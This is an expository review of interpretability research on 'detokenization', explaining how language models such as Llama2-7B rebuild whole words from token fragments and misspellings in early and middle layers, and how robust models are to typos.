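# Guy Kaplan's "From Tokens to Words" and the early detokenization stage in language models

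## Earlier claims that early layers turn tokens into words

A large language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which a separate program, the tokenizer, chooses from a fixed list called its vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, but rarer words are split into fragments, so "unhappiness" may reach the model as "un", "h" and "appiness". No single fragment has the meaning of the whole word, yet models routinely handle such words correctly. In *From Tokens to Words*, a paper from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) argue that a model rebuilds the whole word, mostly in its early and middle layers, and can represent more words than its tokenizer lists. They call this process detokenization, and the stock of words it gives access to an inner lexicon.

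The idea was about two years old by then. Three earlier studies had reported signs of it, each with a different method.

### From tokens to hidden states

Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair in a large sample of text, adding each merged pair to the vocabulary until it is full. GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019 that researchers still study, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Frequent words become single tokens, while rare words remain split into fragments. Where a word is split depends only on frequency, which is why "appiness" spans the boundary between "happy" and "ness".

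The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Llama2-7B, the main model in the Kaplan paper, has 32 layers, numbered from zero. A token position's vector after a given layer is called its hidden state at that layer. Each layer adds its output to the vector it received, and researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

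A layer has two parts, attention and a feedforward network (FFN, or MLP). Attention moves information between positions through several heads that work in parallel, each with its own pattern of which positions it draws on. The feedforward network transforms the vector at each position separately. It does this through a long intermediate list of numbers. Each entry in that list is a neuron, which "fires" when its value is high.

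In the models discussed here, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so "appiness" cannot influence the hidden state at "un". If the model assembles "unhappiness" from its fragments, the last token is the first position where all of them are available.

One more tool is needed, ablation: researchers remove a component's output and see what breaks.

### Neurons that fire on words and phrases

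Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, coined the term "de-tokenization" while working on something else. The group, at the AI company Anthropic, wanted neurons that people could understand. In ordinary models a single neuron often fires on several unrelated things, and the group had made almost no progress with the neurons of early layers. So they changed the activation function, the formula that sets how strongly each neuron fires, to

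SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x).

Softmax turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to one, with the largest numbers getting most of the total. Multiplying each number by its share shrinks small values much more than large ones. The list (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0), and (4, 0, 0, 0) hardly changes, but (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4). A concept represented by one neuron therefore keeps most of its strength, while a concept spread thinly over many neurons is weakened, which favors aligning concepts with neurons during training.

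The group then looked at the text that made neurons fire in SoLU models of 16 to 64 layers, and noticed that the neurons' roles varied with depth. One early neuron fired on "ing" in "Trend|ing", where the bar marks the cut between tokens. Three others fired on "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans respectively, but not on the English word. Neurons in the middle layers responded to more abstract features; one fired on numbers only when they counted people. Near the output, the group found neurons that seemed to do the reverse of the early ones, turning words back into tokens, which they called "re-tokenization". A neuron in the last layer fired on "st" and made "rag" more likely to come next, as a model must do to write "st|rag|glers" one token at a time.

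The examples are few, and the researchers picked them by hand. Elhage and colleagues called the layout "very preliminary" and said they were not very confident in most of their readings of single neurons. Their one systematic measurement tested whether neurons are interpretable, not what they do. Some of the researchers spent a minute or two on each neuron, without knowing which model it came from, and marked it interpretable if a single rule covered 80% of its strongest firings. They marked about 35% of neurons interpretable in ordinary models and about 60% in SoLU models of up to 40 layers, but at 64 layers the figures were 33% and 42%. In a note added later, they grew more pessimistic about the measure, because strong firings reveal little about what a neuron does when it fires weakly. They also suspected that SoLU had merely hidden some features. To recover lost performance, they had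 added a normalising step after the activation function, and that step can scale faint, spread-out signals back up.

The term "de-tokenization" is also ambiguous, because from the start it covered two processes. One is joining tokens into a word, as the "Trend|ing" neuron does. The other is distinguishing different uses of a single token, as the "die" neurons do. Only the first is relevant to how a model recovers a word from fragments.

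In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied the idea in ordinary models, using seven sizes of the open Pythia family, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They started with a phrase and searched for neurons that matched it, whereas the Anthropic group had looked for a theme in neurons it had already picked out. They used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a property of the text from a model's internal values. They limited each probe to a few neurons, sometimes just one, so that a successful probe also indicated where the information was.

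They chose 21 compounds whose two words mean something different together than apart, such as "social security", "prime factors" and "blood pressure". For each compound they collected 2,000 short snippets ending in the compound, 4,000 ending in its first word followed by a different word, and 4,000 ending in its second word preceded by a different word. The probe used neuron activations at the last token. Because each half of the compound also appears in the counterexamples, a neuron that only detects "security" fails the test. Many single neurons distinguished the compound from the counterexamples almost perfectly, and the paper shows examples for all 21 compounds from layers 1 to 3 of Pythia 1B.

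The group then ran the same neurons over much more text, and the simple interpretation no longer held. One neuron in layer 1 of the smallest model fires on "factors" in "prime factors", but also on "International Coven" and many other sequences. Over 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest firings fell on the "he" in German words beginning "Schönhe", so anyone who judged it by those 20 examples would have concluded that it detects German.

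Gurnee and colleagues explain this by superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token sequences. Most never occur, but the useful ones still far outnumber the 131,072 neurons of Pythia 1B, so they have to share neurons.

The paper uses the phrase "social security" to show how neurons that each respond to many phrases can together identify one. Three neurons in the same layer all fire on the phrase and mostly stay inactive when only one of the two words is present. Each also fires on unrelated text, sometimes more strongly than on "social security", so no threshold on a single neuron would isolate the phrase. But the unrelated triggers differ from neuron to neuron, so an unrelated phrase typically activates only one of the three. The sum of the three activations therefore separates "social security"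 almost perfectly from every other token combination the researchers observed.

Word sequences suit this scheme unusually well because they exclude one another. Only one two-token sequence can end at a given position, so the network never has to read off two at once. An idealised construction in the paper's appendix shows how far that can go. Suppose *n* phrases must fit into just two numbers. Give each phrase a direction, equally spaced around a circle of radius α. When phrase *i* is present, the score for phrase *j* is

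α² cos(2π|i − j| / n) + b,

and the network sets anything below zero to zero. The right phrase scores exactly 1 and all others 0 if α²(1 − cos(2π/n)) = 1 and b = −α² cos(2π/n). With five phrases, α² is about 1.45 and *b* about −0.45. The right phrase gets 1.45 − 0.45 = 1, its two neighbours on the circle get 0.45 − 0.45 = 0, and the remaining two fall below zero. With a hundred phrases α² has to be about 507 and *b* about −506.

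Crowding should therefore produce large weight norms paired with strongly negative biases. The group found this combination, and it was far more marked in the first quarter of the FFN layers than in the rest. They treat it as only suggestive, because the construction has one output neuron for every phrase, which real models don't have, and something other than superposition could produce the same weights.

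This is better evidence than the SoLU neurons offered. The models are ordinary, the counterexamples are well chosen, and single neurons beat random mixtures of neurons at spotting the compounds, which suggests that individual neurons are meaningful units. But as the paper states, finding information in a layer with a probe is only weak evidence that the model uses it. Also, all 21 compounds are pairs of whole words. The models mark "social security" as a unit, so they plausibly do the same for "un|h|appiness", but the paper didn't test that.

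### Removing layers, and heads that join fragments

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, moved from single neurons to whole layers. They either deleted a layer, so that the residual stream passed by unchanged, or swapped two neighbouring layers. The main runs used GPT-2 and Pythia models. A revised version, presented at NeurIPS 2025, adds Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5, bringing the total to 16 models, and applies both interventions to all of them on standard benchmarks.

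Models were surprisingly robust to this, keeping 72–95% of their original top-1 accuracy, which counts only the token a model ranks as most likely, without any retraining. Most middle layers could be removed with little harm, but removing the first layer spread the models' predictions thinly over many tokens and made benchmark scores collapse. Lad and colleagues proposed four stages of inference based on these differences between layers and on measurements of attention and neurons at each depth.

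| Stage | What the layers do | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine nearby tokens into coherent words and entities | Severe damage when the first layer goes; attention stays close by |
| Feature engineering | Build up features that depend on context | Probes read word meaning in context best around the middle layers, while the next-token prediction barely advances |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn features into candidate next tokens | Neurons that raise the probability of particular tokens become common |
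| Residual sharpening | Strip out features that add noise to the prediction | Neurons that lower token probabilities take over; the prediction grows more certain |

The NeurIPS version of the abstract for *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* calls the last stage "residual calibration" and the whole scheme a hypothesis. This caution is appropriate because, according to the paper, the boundaries between stages are approximate, one layer may belong to several stages at once, and individual tokens may take their own paths.

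The damage from deleting layer 0 shows that the layer matters, but on its own it is little evidence that the layer turns tokens into words. Every later layer was trained on layer 0's output, so deleting it gives them vectors unlike any in training, and predictions would collapse whatever layer 0 had been doing. Lad and colleagues partly concede this when they describe the first layer as less a normal layer than "an extension of the embedding", the embedding being the initial vector for each token.

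Pythia runs attention and the FFN in parallel within each layer, so its first FFN receives only the current token and cannot respond to a pair of tokens or build a word from them. Gurnee and colleagues left layer 0 out of their compound-word analysis for this reason. Yet Pythia depends on layer 0 as heavily as other models do, so at least some of the damage from deleting that layer may have nothing to do with joining tokens. Isolating word-building would require comparing the damage on words split into several tokens with the damage on single-token words, but the deletion experiments averaged over random stretches of text.

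The other evidence for the first stage is more direct. If early layers join fragments, their attention should stay local, and early heads do give a larger share of their attention to the preceding five tokens than later heads do. Local attention alone would also fit a model that tracks grammar or short phrases, but the paper also gives more specific evidence, a head it calls a "subjoiner" (head 5 in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B). *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) defines subjoiner heads as those that attend exclusively to earlier fragments of the current token's word. Gonçalo Correia and colleagues first found such heads in translation models in 2019.

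Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, found such heads in Llama2-7B too. They ran 1,000 sentences through the model and measured how much each attention head and FFN contributed to the hidden states. The pattern of contributions depended strongly on whether a token was the first fragment of its word or a later one, and heads that merge fragments were important across ordinary text, not just on tasks designed to elicit them. This evidence concerns split words rather than phrases. It shows that information travels from the earlier fragments to the later ones, but not what the model does with that information.

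In some models the travelling starts in layer 0 itself. GPT-2 runs attention before the FFN in each layer, so its first FFN, unlike Pythia's, does receive information from neighbouring tokens. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, examined the weights of that first attention layer without running any text through the model. The score that decides how much one token attends to another splits into six terms, and one of them compares the two tokens' vectors:

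e_i W e_jᵀ / (σ_i σ_j),

where e_i and e_j are the vectors of the current and the earlier token, *W* is a matrix of the head's learned weights, and the σs are normalising factors. The researchers fixed "iens" as the current token and scored all 50,257 tokens as possible predecessors. In two of the twelve heads "sap" came first, as in "sapiens", and in one of those two "Al" came second, as in "Aliens". For "tarian" one head ranked "Liber" first. Other terms in the score, which depend on position, favour nearby tokens whatever they are.

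The best head's scores separated token pairs that are frequent in real text from the rest with an average AUROC of 0.88 across the whole vocabulary, where 0.5 is chance. So the first layer of GPT-2 at least has the means to start joining fragments, and deleting it would remove that ability along with everything else the layer does. Kamoda and colleagues say this explains only part of the process. A word that arrives as a single token needs no joining, so something must turn the mechanism off for such words, and they had not found what does this.

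Kaplan and colleagues fairly describe the earlier observations of detokenization as "specific case studies". Elhage's group reported a few neurons in purpose-built models, Gurnee's examined 21 phrases, and Lad's found a layer whose removal breaks the model, for reasons that remain uncertain. None of the three had tested thousands of words to count how often a model recovers the whole word from its fragments. Nor had they shown where the model represents the whole word. A neuron that fires on "Trend|ing" might contribute only slightly to a hidden state that otherwise still represents "ing", or that hidden state might by then represent "Trending" much as a single token would. They also left open which component supplies the word. Attention could assemble it from the fragments alone, or the fragments could cue something already stored in the FFNs, which is the explanation Kaplan's group came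 to favour.

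## Recovering words from split and misspelled input

Kaplan and colleagues first asked whether a model's hidden states differ between real words and gibberish. They drew 10,000 English words from the Gutenberg corpus, a collection of digitised books, choosing words that Llama2-7B's tokenizer splits into two, three or four tokens. They then made nonwords such as "nonwith" and "quadruropic" by shuffling tokens between words while keeping each token in its usual place, so that "ing" still came at the end.

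For each layer, Kaplan and his colleagues took the hidden state at the last token and classified it as a word or a nonword by its four nearest neighbours among labelled examples. Half the items were words, so guessing would score 50%. Accuracy was close to that in the first few layers, rose steeply between layers 2 and 6, and peaked at 89% at layer 13.

The fragments of a real word often occur together, and those of a shuffled nonword rarely do, so the classifier might have detected familiar sequences rather than words. To check, the group repeated the test at the second-to-last token of longer words, such as the "h" in "un|h|appiness". The fragments up to that point also often occur together, but the word is incomplete. Accuracy there was only 61%, so familiar neighbouring fragments can't by themselves explain the 89%.

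The control doesn't fully rule out familiarity. A complete word is also a sequence that appeared in the training data, and the last token has one more fragment of context than the token before it. The real words that the classifier rejected were often rare, such as "Unitarianism", and the nonwords it accepted resembled real words. Either a lexicon with gaps or a graded measure of how familiar a sequence is would produce these errors.

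### Reading the word out of a hidden state

A stronger test is to read out which word the hidden state represents. To do this, the group adapted the logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. To predict the next token, a model compares its final hidden state with a vector for each token in the vocabulary, called an output embedding, and gives the best match the highest probability. The logit lens makes the same comparison using the hidden state from an earlier layer.

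Output embeddings are suited to reading the *next* token, and Kaplan's group wanted the current word. They therefore used the input embeddings, the tokens' initial vectors. For a hidden state *h*, the reading is the token *t* whose input embedding e_t gives the largest value of

h · e_t.

After "ca|ts", output embeddings might yield "and" or "are", whereas input embeddings should yield "cats" if the model has joined the fragments. A version using cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of two vectors, gave nearly identical results.

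This works only for words that have an input embedding, so the group artificially split words that the tokenizer lists as single tokens. They went through WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and cut each such word of more than three letters into two to five random pieces. They kept the 100 tokens that preceded each split word in the article as context. A retrieval counted as correct only if the original word was the closest match in the whole vocabulary.

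In Llama2-7B, the retrieval rate passed 80% near layer 15 and then declined, possibly because the hidden state shifts toward predicting the next token. The group retrieved 93.2% of the words in at least one layer. This count is more lenient because each layer is another attempt, but few of the matches can be due to chance because the vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens.

Unlike splitting, a typo changes a word's letters. The researchers swapped two letters, deleted one or inserted one, which usually breaks a word into several tokens. "Development" is a single token, but "develpoment" becomes "de|vel|p|oment", and "develfopment" becomes "dev|elf|op|ment". Joining these pieces only reproduces the misspelling, so the model must also recover the intended word. The logit lens retrieved the intended word for about 40% of the misspellings at the best layer, again around layer 15, and for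 66% in at least one layer. Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B did better on typos, and their retrieval rates rose and fell across the layers in much the same way.

Retrieval was only slightly lower without the preceding 100 tokens, which could have helped the model guess the word. *Word Form Matters* (2025) supports this finding with tests on instruction-tuned Llama 3 models that varied both how thoroughly a word's letters were scrambled and how much of the surrounding text remained. How well the models reconstructed the word's meaning depended largely on the scrambling and little on the context.

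### Does the model use the word it recovers?

A model could represent the right word in a middle layer and still continue the text badly. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, measured the link between the two. They ran each word through the model twice, once as a single token and once split in two, and compared the hidden states at the last token near the end of the network (layer 30 in Llama2-7B). They call the result canonicity:

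canonicity = cos(h_split, h_single).

A value of 1 means the two hidden states point in the same direction. Because both come from the same layer, the measure still works after the hidden state stops resembling the current word's input embedding, when the logit lens can no longer identify the word.

When "advanced" is split as "ad|vanced", Llama2-7B predicts nearly the same continuations as after the intact word, such as "technology". When it is split as "advance|d", the model predicts "raft" and "iet", as though the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet", even though this split follows English grammar. Similarly, "sh|own" works but "show|n" doesn't, and "med|ian" works but "media|n" leads to "nation". Splitting off only the final letter is an obvious risk, but "ge|nder" and "cr|ied" fail too.

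Busigin and Pinter ranked all the splits by canonicity. The model's most likely next token after a split word matched its choice for the intact word 78% of the time in the top fifth and 24% in the bottom fifth. Copying activations from a successful split into a failed one also improved the predictions, so the link is more than a correlation. But the inputs contained only the word itself, so the results don't show how often a bad split disrupts a model's predictions in the middle of a sentence. Busigin and Pinter also acknowledge that a model might represent a word usefully in a way that doesn't resemble its single-token form, which canonicity would count as a partial failure.

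In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) split entire prompts randomly into smaller tokens or into single characters. They tested instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to follow requests, on 20 benchmarks. Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its usual performance with random splits and 90.8% with single characters. Llama-3.1-8B kept 87.7% and 79.4%, and OLMo-2-7B kept 73.1% and 62.0%.

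Base models, which have learned only to continue text, did far worse. When they received prompts one character at a time, at best about 32% of the words they wrote were among the 10,000 most common in English. One answer to a recipe request began "I aam glade tio hear". Most of the improvement came with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model trains on example instructions and responses.

To find out which parts of that stage mattered, Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model in several ways. A plain "Question" and "Answer" format was enough to produce the ability. When they ran instructions and responses together with nothing between them, the share of common words fell from 79% to 7%. The share was also low, at 18%, when they kept the format but filled it with ordinary passages cut in two. The model apparently has to learn that a response is a separate turn and need not continue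 the style of the prompt.

Their explanation is that base models understand the words but mistake the unusual tokens for misspellings and imitate them. Two experiments tested this on Llama-3.1-8B. When asked to repeat an oddly split word and correct any typos, the base model succeeded 90.8% of the time and the instruction-tuned model 92.0%. When asked to pick the misspelled word from a pair containing a real misspelling and a correct word in unusual tokens, they scored 48.2% and 55.8%, close to chance.

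The repetition result agrees with Kaplan and colleagues, who found that Llama2-7B recovers words without instruction tuning. On this account, pretraining teaches the model to recover words, and fine-tuning changes what it writes afterwards. The misspelling result is weaker evidence, because a model that was bad at the task would also score at chance.

In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models depend on the recovered words. They also read hidden states with input embeddings, but used a more lenient criterion, counting a word as recovered if it ranked among the top five matches at any position. They then removed each word's direction from the hidden states at its characters, in every layer from a chosen one to the last. Accuracy dropped substantially when the removal started in early layers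 and hardly at all when it started late. Starting earlier also removes more in total, so the size of the difference is hard to interpret, but the models clearly needed something that the intervention removed.

A model can recover many words and still handle split input poorly. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, Qwen2.5-7B's word recovery score peaked at 54% with single-character input, and its accuracy fell by only 2.3 points. Llama-3.2-3B's recovery score peaked at 70%, but its accuracy fell by 35.8 points. Timing may be part of the reason, since Llama recovered only about a quarter of the words in its early layers, and removing words in later layers did little harm. Within a model family, models with stronger early recovery lost less accuracy.

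### Neurons and heads that respond to typos

A typo usually changes both a word's letters and its number of tokens. Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors*, separated the two effects. Models had to name a word from its definition, for example "cygnet" from "a young swan". The researchers prepared each definition in a clean version, a version with a typo ("you|neg") and a correctly spelled version with as many tokens as the typo ("y|oung"). They scored each neuron by

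Δ = a_typo − max(a_clean, a_split),

where each *a* is the neuron's average activation on that version. A high score means that the neuron responds to the misspelling itself and not just to the extra tokens. The researchers called the top 0.5% "typo neurons".

All the models had many typo neurons in their middle layers. The Gemma 2 models also had many in early layers, whereas Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 had more in late ones. Tsuji and colleagues conclude that the middle-layer neurons correct typos using the wider context. They base this mostly on earlier work about what middle layers do, and the weak effect of context in *Word Form Matters* is evidence against their conclusion.

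Switching off the typo neurons in the smallest Gemma 2 model lowered accuracy on misspelled definitions from 86% to 73%, while switching off the same number of random neurons had almost no effect. But accuracy on clean definitions also fell, from 100% to 84%, so these neurons evidently contribute to reading in general. The results for attention heads were weaker still, since removing random heads in the two larger Gemma models did more damage than removing the heads most sensitive to typos. The method also can't distinguish a neuron that repairs a typo from one that the typo disrupts. These results show no sign of a dedicated spell-checker, as one would expect if models handle misspelled words with the same mechanisms as other words.

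### What typos cost in practice

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, simulated typing errors based on real keyboard layouts and tested 18 open models in 12 languages. With typos in 10% of words, the instruction-tuned models lost between 3.7% and 9.9% of their average scores. The largest Gemma model lost the least. Performance held up best in English, and losses were often larger in languages with non-Latin scripts, such as Bengali and Hindi.

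Instruction tuning didn't make the models more robust, and in many cases the tuned versions lost as much performance as their base versions or more. This seems to contradict Zheng and colleagues, but the tests differed. Zheng and colleagues gave the models entire prompts in single characters, and the base models failed to write fluently afterward. Zhao and colleagues left the task instructions clean and scored answers and translations. Fine-tuning could well stop a model from imitating errors without making it better at recovering the intended words.

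Other recent measurements show modest but persistent losses. In French, *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026) reports drops of 0.89 to 4.02 points for heavy keyboard typos across six models. *Brittlebench* (2026) found that typos and spacing changes lowered the scores of even its largest models by several points, and that Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 were also susceptible. High accuracy on clean text does not guarantee robustness to typos. Of the 41 models in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026), Qwen2-7B was the most accurate without typos, but typos lowered its accuracy nearly nine times as much as that of Qwen2.5-7B, which lost 1.3 points. That comparison used only one random set of typos.

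Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, found larger losses after changing one character in each of 10% of the words. Keyboard slips lowered GPT-5.4's average score over four benchmarks from 90.8% to 81.5%, and from 90.5% to 75.8% in its reasoning mode. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, swapping letters lowered Qwen3.5-9B's score from 84.5% to 56.9%. Inserting fillers such as "um" had little effect, so the longer prompt didn't cause the losses.

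The damage from a typo depends partly on which fragments it produces. Zhu and colleagues also tested character confusions typical of scanned text. These broke words into even more pieces than swapped letters did, but left Llama-3.3-70B's mathematics scores nearly intact, apparently because the pieces were familiar. *LiteToken* (2026) gives an opposite example, in which "asssembly" becomes "ass|sembly". Models rarely see the token "sembly" in training, so they can hardly use it to look up the word. Removing such leftover tokens from the vocabulary reduced the points Qwen-3-8B lost on misspelled questions from 1.78 to 0.82.

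An inner lexicon helps to explain why many typos do little harm, but accuracy on a task also depends on whether the model needs the damaged word. Zhu and colleagues found that accuracy on mathematics problems fell by 21 points when typos were in the relevant part of the problem and by 2.5 points when they were in an irrelevant sentence added to it. Numerals are the extreme case, because if "48" turns into "84", the result is still a valid number and an inner lexicon can't reveal the mistake. Among problems that models had solved without typos, swapped characters led to a wrong answer 77% of the time when they were in a numeral and 33% of the time otherwise. Zhao and colleagues deliberately kept typos out of numbers, which may be one reason their losses were smaller.

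## How early layers assemble a word, and how to read their features

By the middle layers, the hidden state at a split word's last token usually matches the whole word. According to Kaplan and colleagues, attention first brings information from the word's earlier tokens to the last one, and the FFNs then use that information to retrieve the word.

### Attention gathers the fragments

To test the first step, the group took 5,571 two-token words from 1,000 Wikipedia articles and measured the attention from the second token to the first at each layer of Llama2-7B. They compared this with the attention from single-token words to the token before them, which belongs to a different word.

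In layers 1 and 2, attention to the preceding token was significantly higher inside words than between them. Attention inside words then fell by up to 90% and was lower than attention between words from layer 3 to layer 17. Words of three and four tokens followed much the same pattern. In six of the later layers, attention was again higher inside words, possibly because attention matters less by then.

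Lad and colleagues had found only that early attention stays local. These measurements show that early layers also treat a fragment of the same word differently from a neighbouring word. But an attention weight shows only where a token draws information from, not what information moves or whether the model's output depends on it.

### FFNs supply the word

An FFN's output is a weighted sum,

FFN(x) = Σᵢ nᵢ(x) vᵢ,

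where nᵢ(x) is how strongly neuron *i* fires on the input *x*, and vᵢ is a fixed vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream. Mor Geva and others had proposed that this works as a memory: an input pattern (the key) activates a neuron, which then contributes its stored vector (the value). Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the inner lexicon is part of this memory.

Kaplan et al. also applied the logit lens to the output of each FFN, instead of the hidden state, for the misspelled words. An FFN output matched the intended word in at least one layer for 70% of the words, compared with 66% for hidden states. (The paper gives 70% in the section on the experiment but 85% in its introduction.) The FFN matches also came a few layers earlier, as expected if the FFNs supply the word.

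The group then took single-token words ending in "ing", "ion" or "est" and split off the suffix, as in "eat|ing". For each word, they set to zero the FFN outputs at the suffix that the logit lens decoded as the whole word. This affected about 5% of layers, or one or two of the 32. The retrieval rate fell from 85% to 18%, while removing the same number of random FFN outputs made almost no difference.

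This result is weaker than it looks, because the logit lens both chose the outputs and scored the result. The hidden state *h* is the sum of the token's input embedding e_x and the attention and FFN outputs of each layer so far, A_l and F_l. Its match with the whole word's embedding e_w is therefore also a sum:

h · e_w = e_x · e_w + Σ_l (A_l · e_w + F_l · e_w).

Removing the FFN outputs that best match e_w will almost certainly lower the total, whether or not the model uses them. But the size of the drop shows that the other components couldn't make up for the loss.

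A second test avoids the problem by scoring a different word from the one that was split. The group split single-token country names in two and asked the model for each country's capital. It answered correctly 95% of the time with intact names and 88% with split ones. With split names, removing random FFN outputs lowered accuracy to 74%, while removing the outputs that matched the country's name lowered it to 41%. The answer for France is "Paris", so a weaker match with "France" doesn't automatically lower the score, and the model must have used something in those outputs to answer.

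It is less clear what the removed outputs contributed. FFNs also add associated facts to the last token of a name, so an output that matches "France" may carry facts about France too. The control removed the same number of outputs, but apparently not from the same layers. If the outputs that match country names cluster in layers that matter more in general, that would explain part of the 33-point difference.

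### Copying activations between words

Busigin and Pinter separated the two steps more cleanly with activation patching, which copies a component's output from one run of the model into another. They split single-token words in two and paired a split that Llama2-7B reconstructs well with one it reconstructs badly. The splits in each pair share either their last token, as in "po|or" (canonicity 0.91) and "err|or" (0.48), or their first, as in "fo|lder" (0.94) and "fo|od" (0.51). They had more than 6,000 pairs of each kind.

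They copied outputs from the successful run into the failed one and measured how far this moved the failed run toward the successful word:

gap closed = (c_patched − c_failed) / (c_successful − c_failed),

where each *c* is the similarity to the successful word near the end of the network. When the first tokens differed, copying the output of layer 1's attention at the last token raised the average similarity from 0.44 to 0.69. The successful splits themselves scored 0.91, so this closed 53% of the gap, more than any other single component did. The model's top prediction for the next token also matched the one after the intact successful word more often, 27.6% of the time instead of 3.5%. Copying from an unrelated word had almost no effect.

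To check whether layer 1 attention has this much influence on any pair of neighbouring tokens, Busigin and Pinter patched ordinary two-word sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat". This closed 6% of the gap, compared with 51% for split words on the same measure. However, "the" and "a" hardly change what "cat" means, so there was little to transfer. Compounds such as "social security" would be a harder test.

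When the first tokens were the same, copying layer 1's attention output closed only 1% of the gap. The design makes this nearly inevitable, because both runs draw on the same earlier token and their attention outputs are almost identical. Copying the output of layer 1's FFN was more informative and closed 53%. Since the same information arrives from "fo" in both runs, whether the model assembles the word depends largely on what the FFN does with "lder" or "od".

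Some of that effect might come from the last token alone. The FFN's output at "lder" presumably carries information about "lder" whatever token comes before it, and this could make the patched run look more like "folder". Copying from an unrelated word closed 12% of the gap, but a better control would copy from "lder" after a different first token.

Both studies nevertheless support the same account of how attention and the FFN assemble a word. Three attention heads in layer 1 account for most of the attention effect, but their output points only very slightly toward the whole word's embedding (cosine similarity of 0.053). Attention therefore seems to supply some information about the earlier token, which the FFN combines with the last token to produce the word.

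### Stored or composed?

Busigin and Pinter disagree with Kaplan's group about how the FFN does this. They multiplied the output of layer 1's FFN by a factor α between 0 and 4. Canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 at α = 0 to 0.95 at α = 1, then declined. Because they saw no sudden jump, they ruled out a discrete key-value lookup.

The experiment can't rule that out. If *h* is the hidden state before the FFN adds its output *f*, they varied α in

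h + αf.

By then the FFN had already produced *f*, so the sum changes smoothly with α whether the FFN looked *f* up in a table or computed it. A better test would shift the FFN's *input* gradually from one word to another and check whether its output jumps.

Kaplan and colleagues describe a "soft" lexicon rather than a discrete lookup, meaning that the model combines several vectors to form a word and may retrieve the same word in more than one layer. The smooth response and the fairly high canonicity that remains without layer 1's FFN are both compatible with this.

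A more important question is whether the model stores each word whole or composes it from parts. Reif, Kaplan and Schwartz, in *Vocab Diet*, show that adding a fixed offset to a base word's embedding can often produce another form of the word:

e(walked) ≈ e(walk) + v_past.

If an FFN adds a similar offset at "ing", its output could make "eat|ing" readable as "eating" without a stored entry for "eating". The first ablation test used only words with regular suffixes, so it can't distinguish an offset from a stored entry.

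Composition is less plausible when the fragments are arbitrary. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) point out in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* that Llama2-7B splits "northeastern" into "n|ort|he|astern". The meanings of these fragments don't combine into the meaning of the word, so the model must have stored something about the sequence.

Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Defragmenting Language Models*, found that models often build longer fragments before the full word. They used Patchscopes, which inserts a hidden state into another prompt and has the model generate text from it. With "L|ay|la", the model could repeat "Lay" from the middle token's hidden state at layer 1, and "Layla" from the last token's at layer 5. The same gradual merging appeared in several languages, including Gujarati. Mehta and colleagues conclude that the lexicon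 is compositional and contains fragments as well as words. But "Lay" contributes nothing to the meaning of "Layla", so the model may be composing only the spelling. A model could well store some words and compose others, and none of these experiments measures the proportion of each.

### The original tokens fade

If a representation of the whole word comes to dominate the hidden state, the separate tokens should become harder to identify from it. Feucht and colleagues tested this in Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B by training linear probes to identify the current token and its neighbours from a hidden state. At the last token of multi-token words and names, the probes' accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers. They report that the information becomes less recoverable around layer 10. At "Wars" in "Star Wars", accuracy dropped for both "Star" and "Wars". There was no similar drop at other tokens.

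This evidence comes from words that the tokenizer actually splits. The patching experiments had to leave these words out because testing canonicity requires a single-token version for comparison. But "erasure" may be too strong a word, since a linear probe may also fail because the model has encoded the tokens differently.

The group also tried to use the effect to list a model's words. For each token, they measured the drop in the probe's confidence between layers 1 and 9,

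δ = P₁(token) − P₉(token).

A sequence scored highly if its own tokens faded and those just before it didn't. The best-scoring sequences in an article on Thelonious Monk included "dramatic" and "twists". But across 500 Wikipedia articles, the method found under 2% of the multi-token words when applied to Llama2-7B. With Llama3-8B, only about 5% of the sequences it found were multi-token words or names. Erasure is clear on average, but it is a poor test of whether a model knows a particular word.

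### Why the layer numbers differ

In Llama2-7B, patching locates most of the word assembly in layers 1 to 6, whereas the logit lens identifies split words best around layer 15. The results differ because patching tests whether the hidden state contains enough information for the remaining layers to finish the word, while the logit lens measures how closely it resembles the word's input embedding. That resemblance can peak much later, as further layers add to the hidden state.

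A simple classifier supports this explanation. Busigin and Pinter used it to predict, from the hidden state at layer 2, whether a two-token split would end with high or low canonicity. It reached an AUROC of 0.94 for isolated words and 0.97 for words in Wikipedia sentences, even though the logit lens can decode hardly any of these words at that layer.

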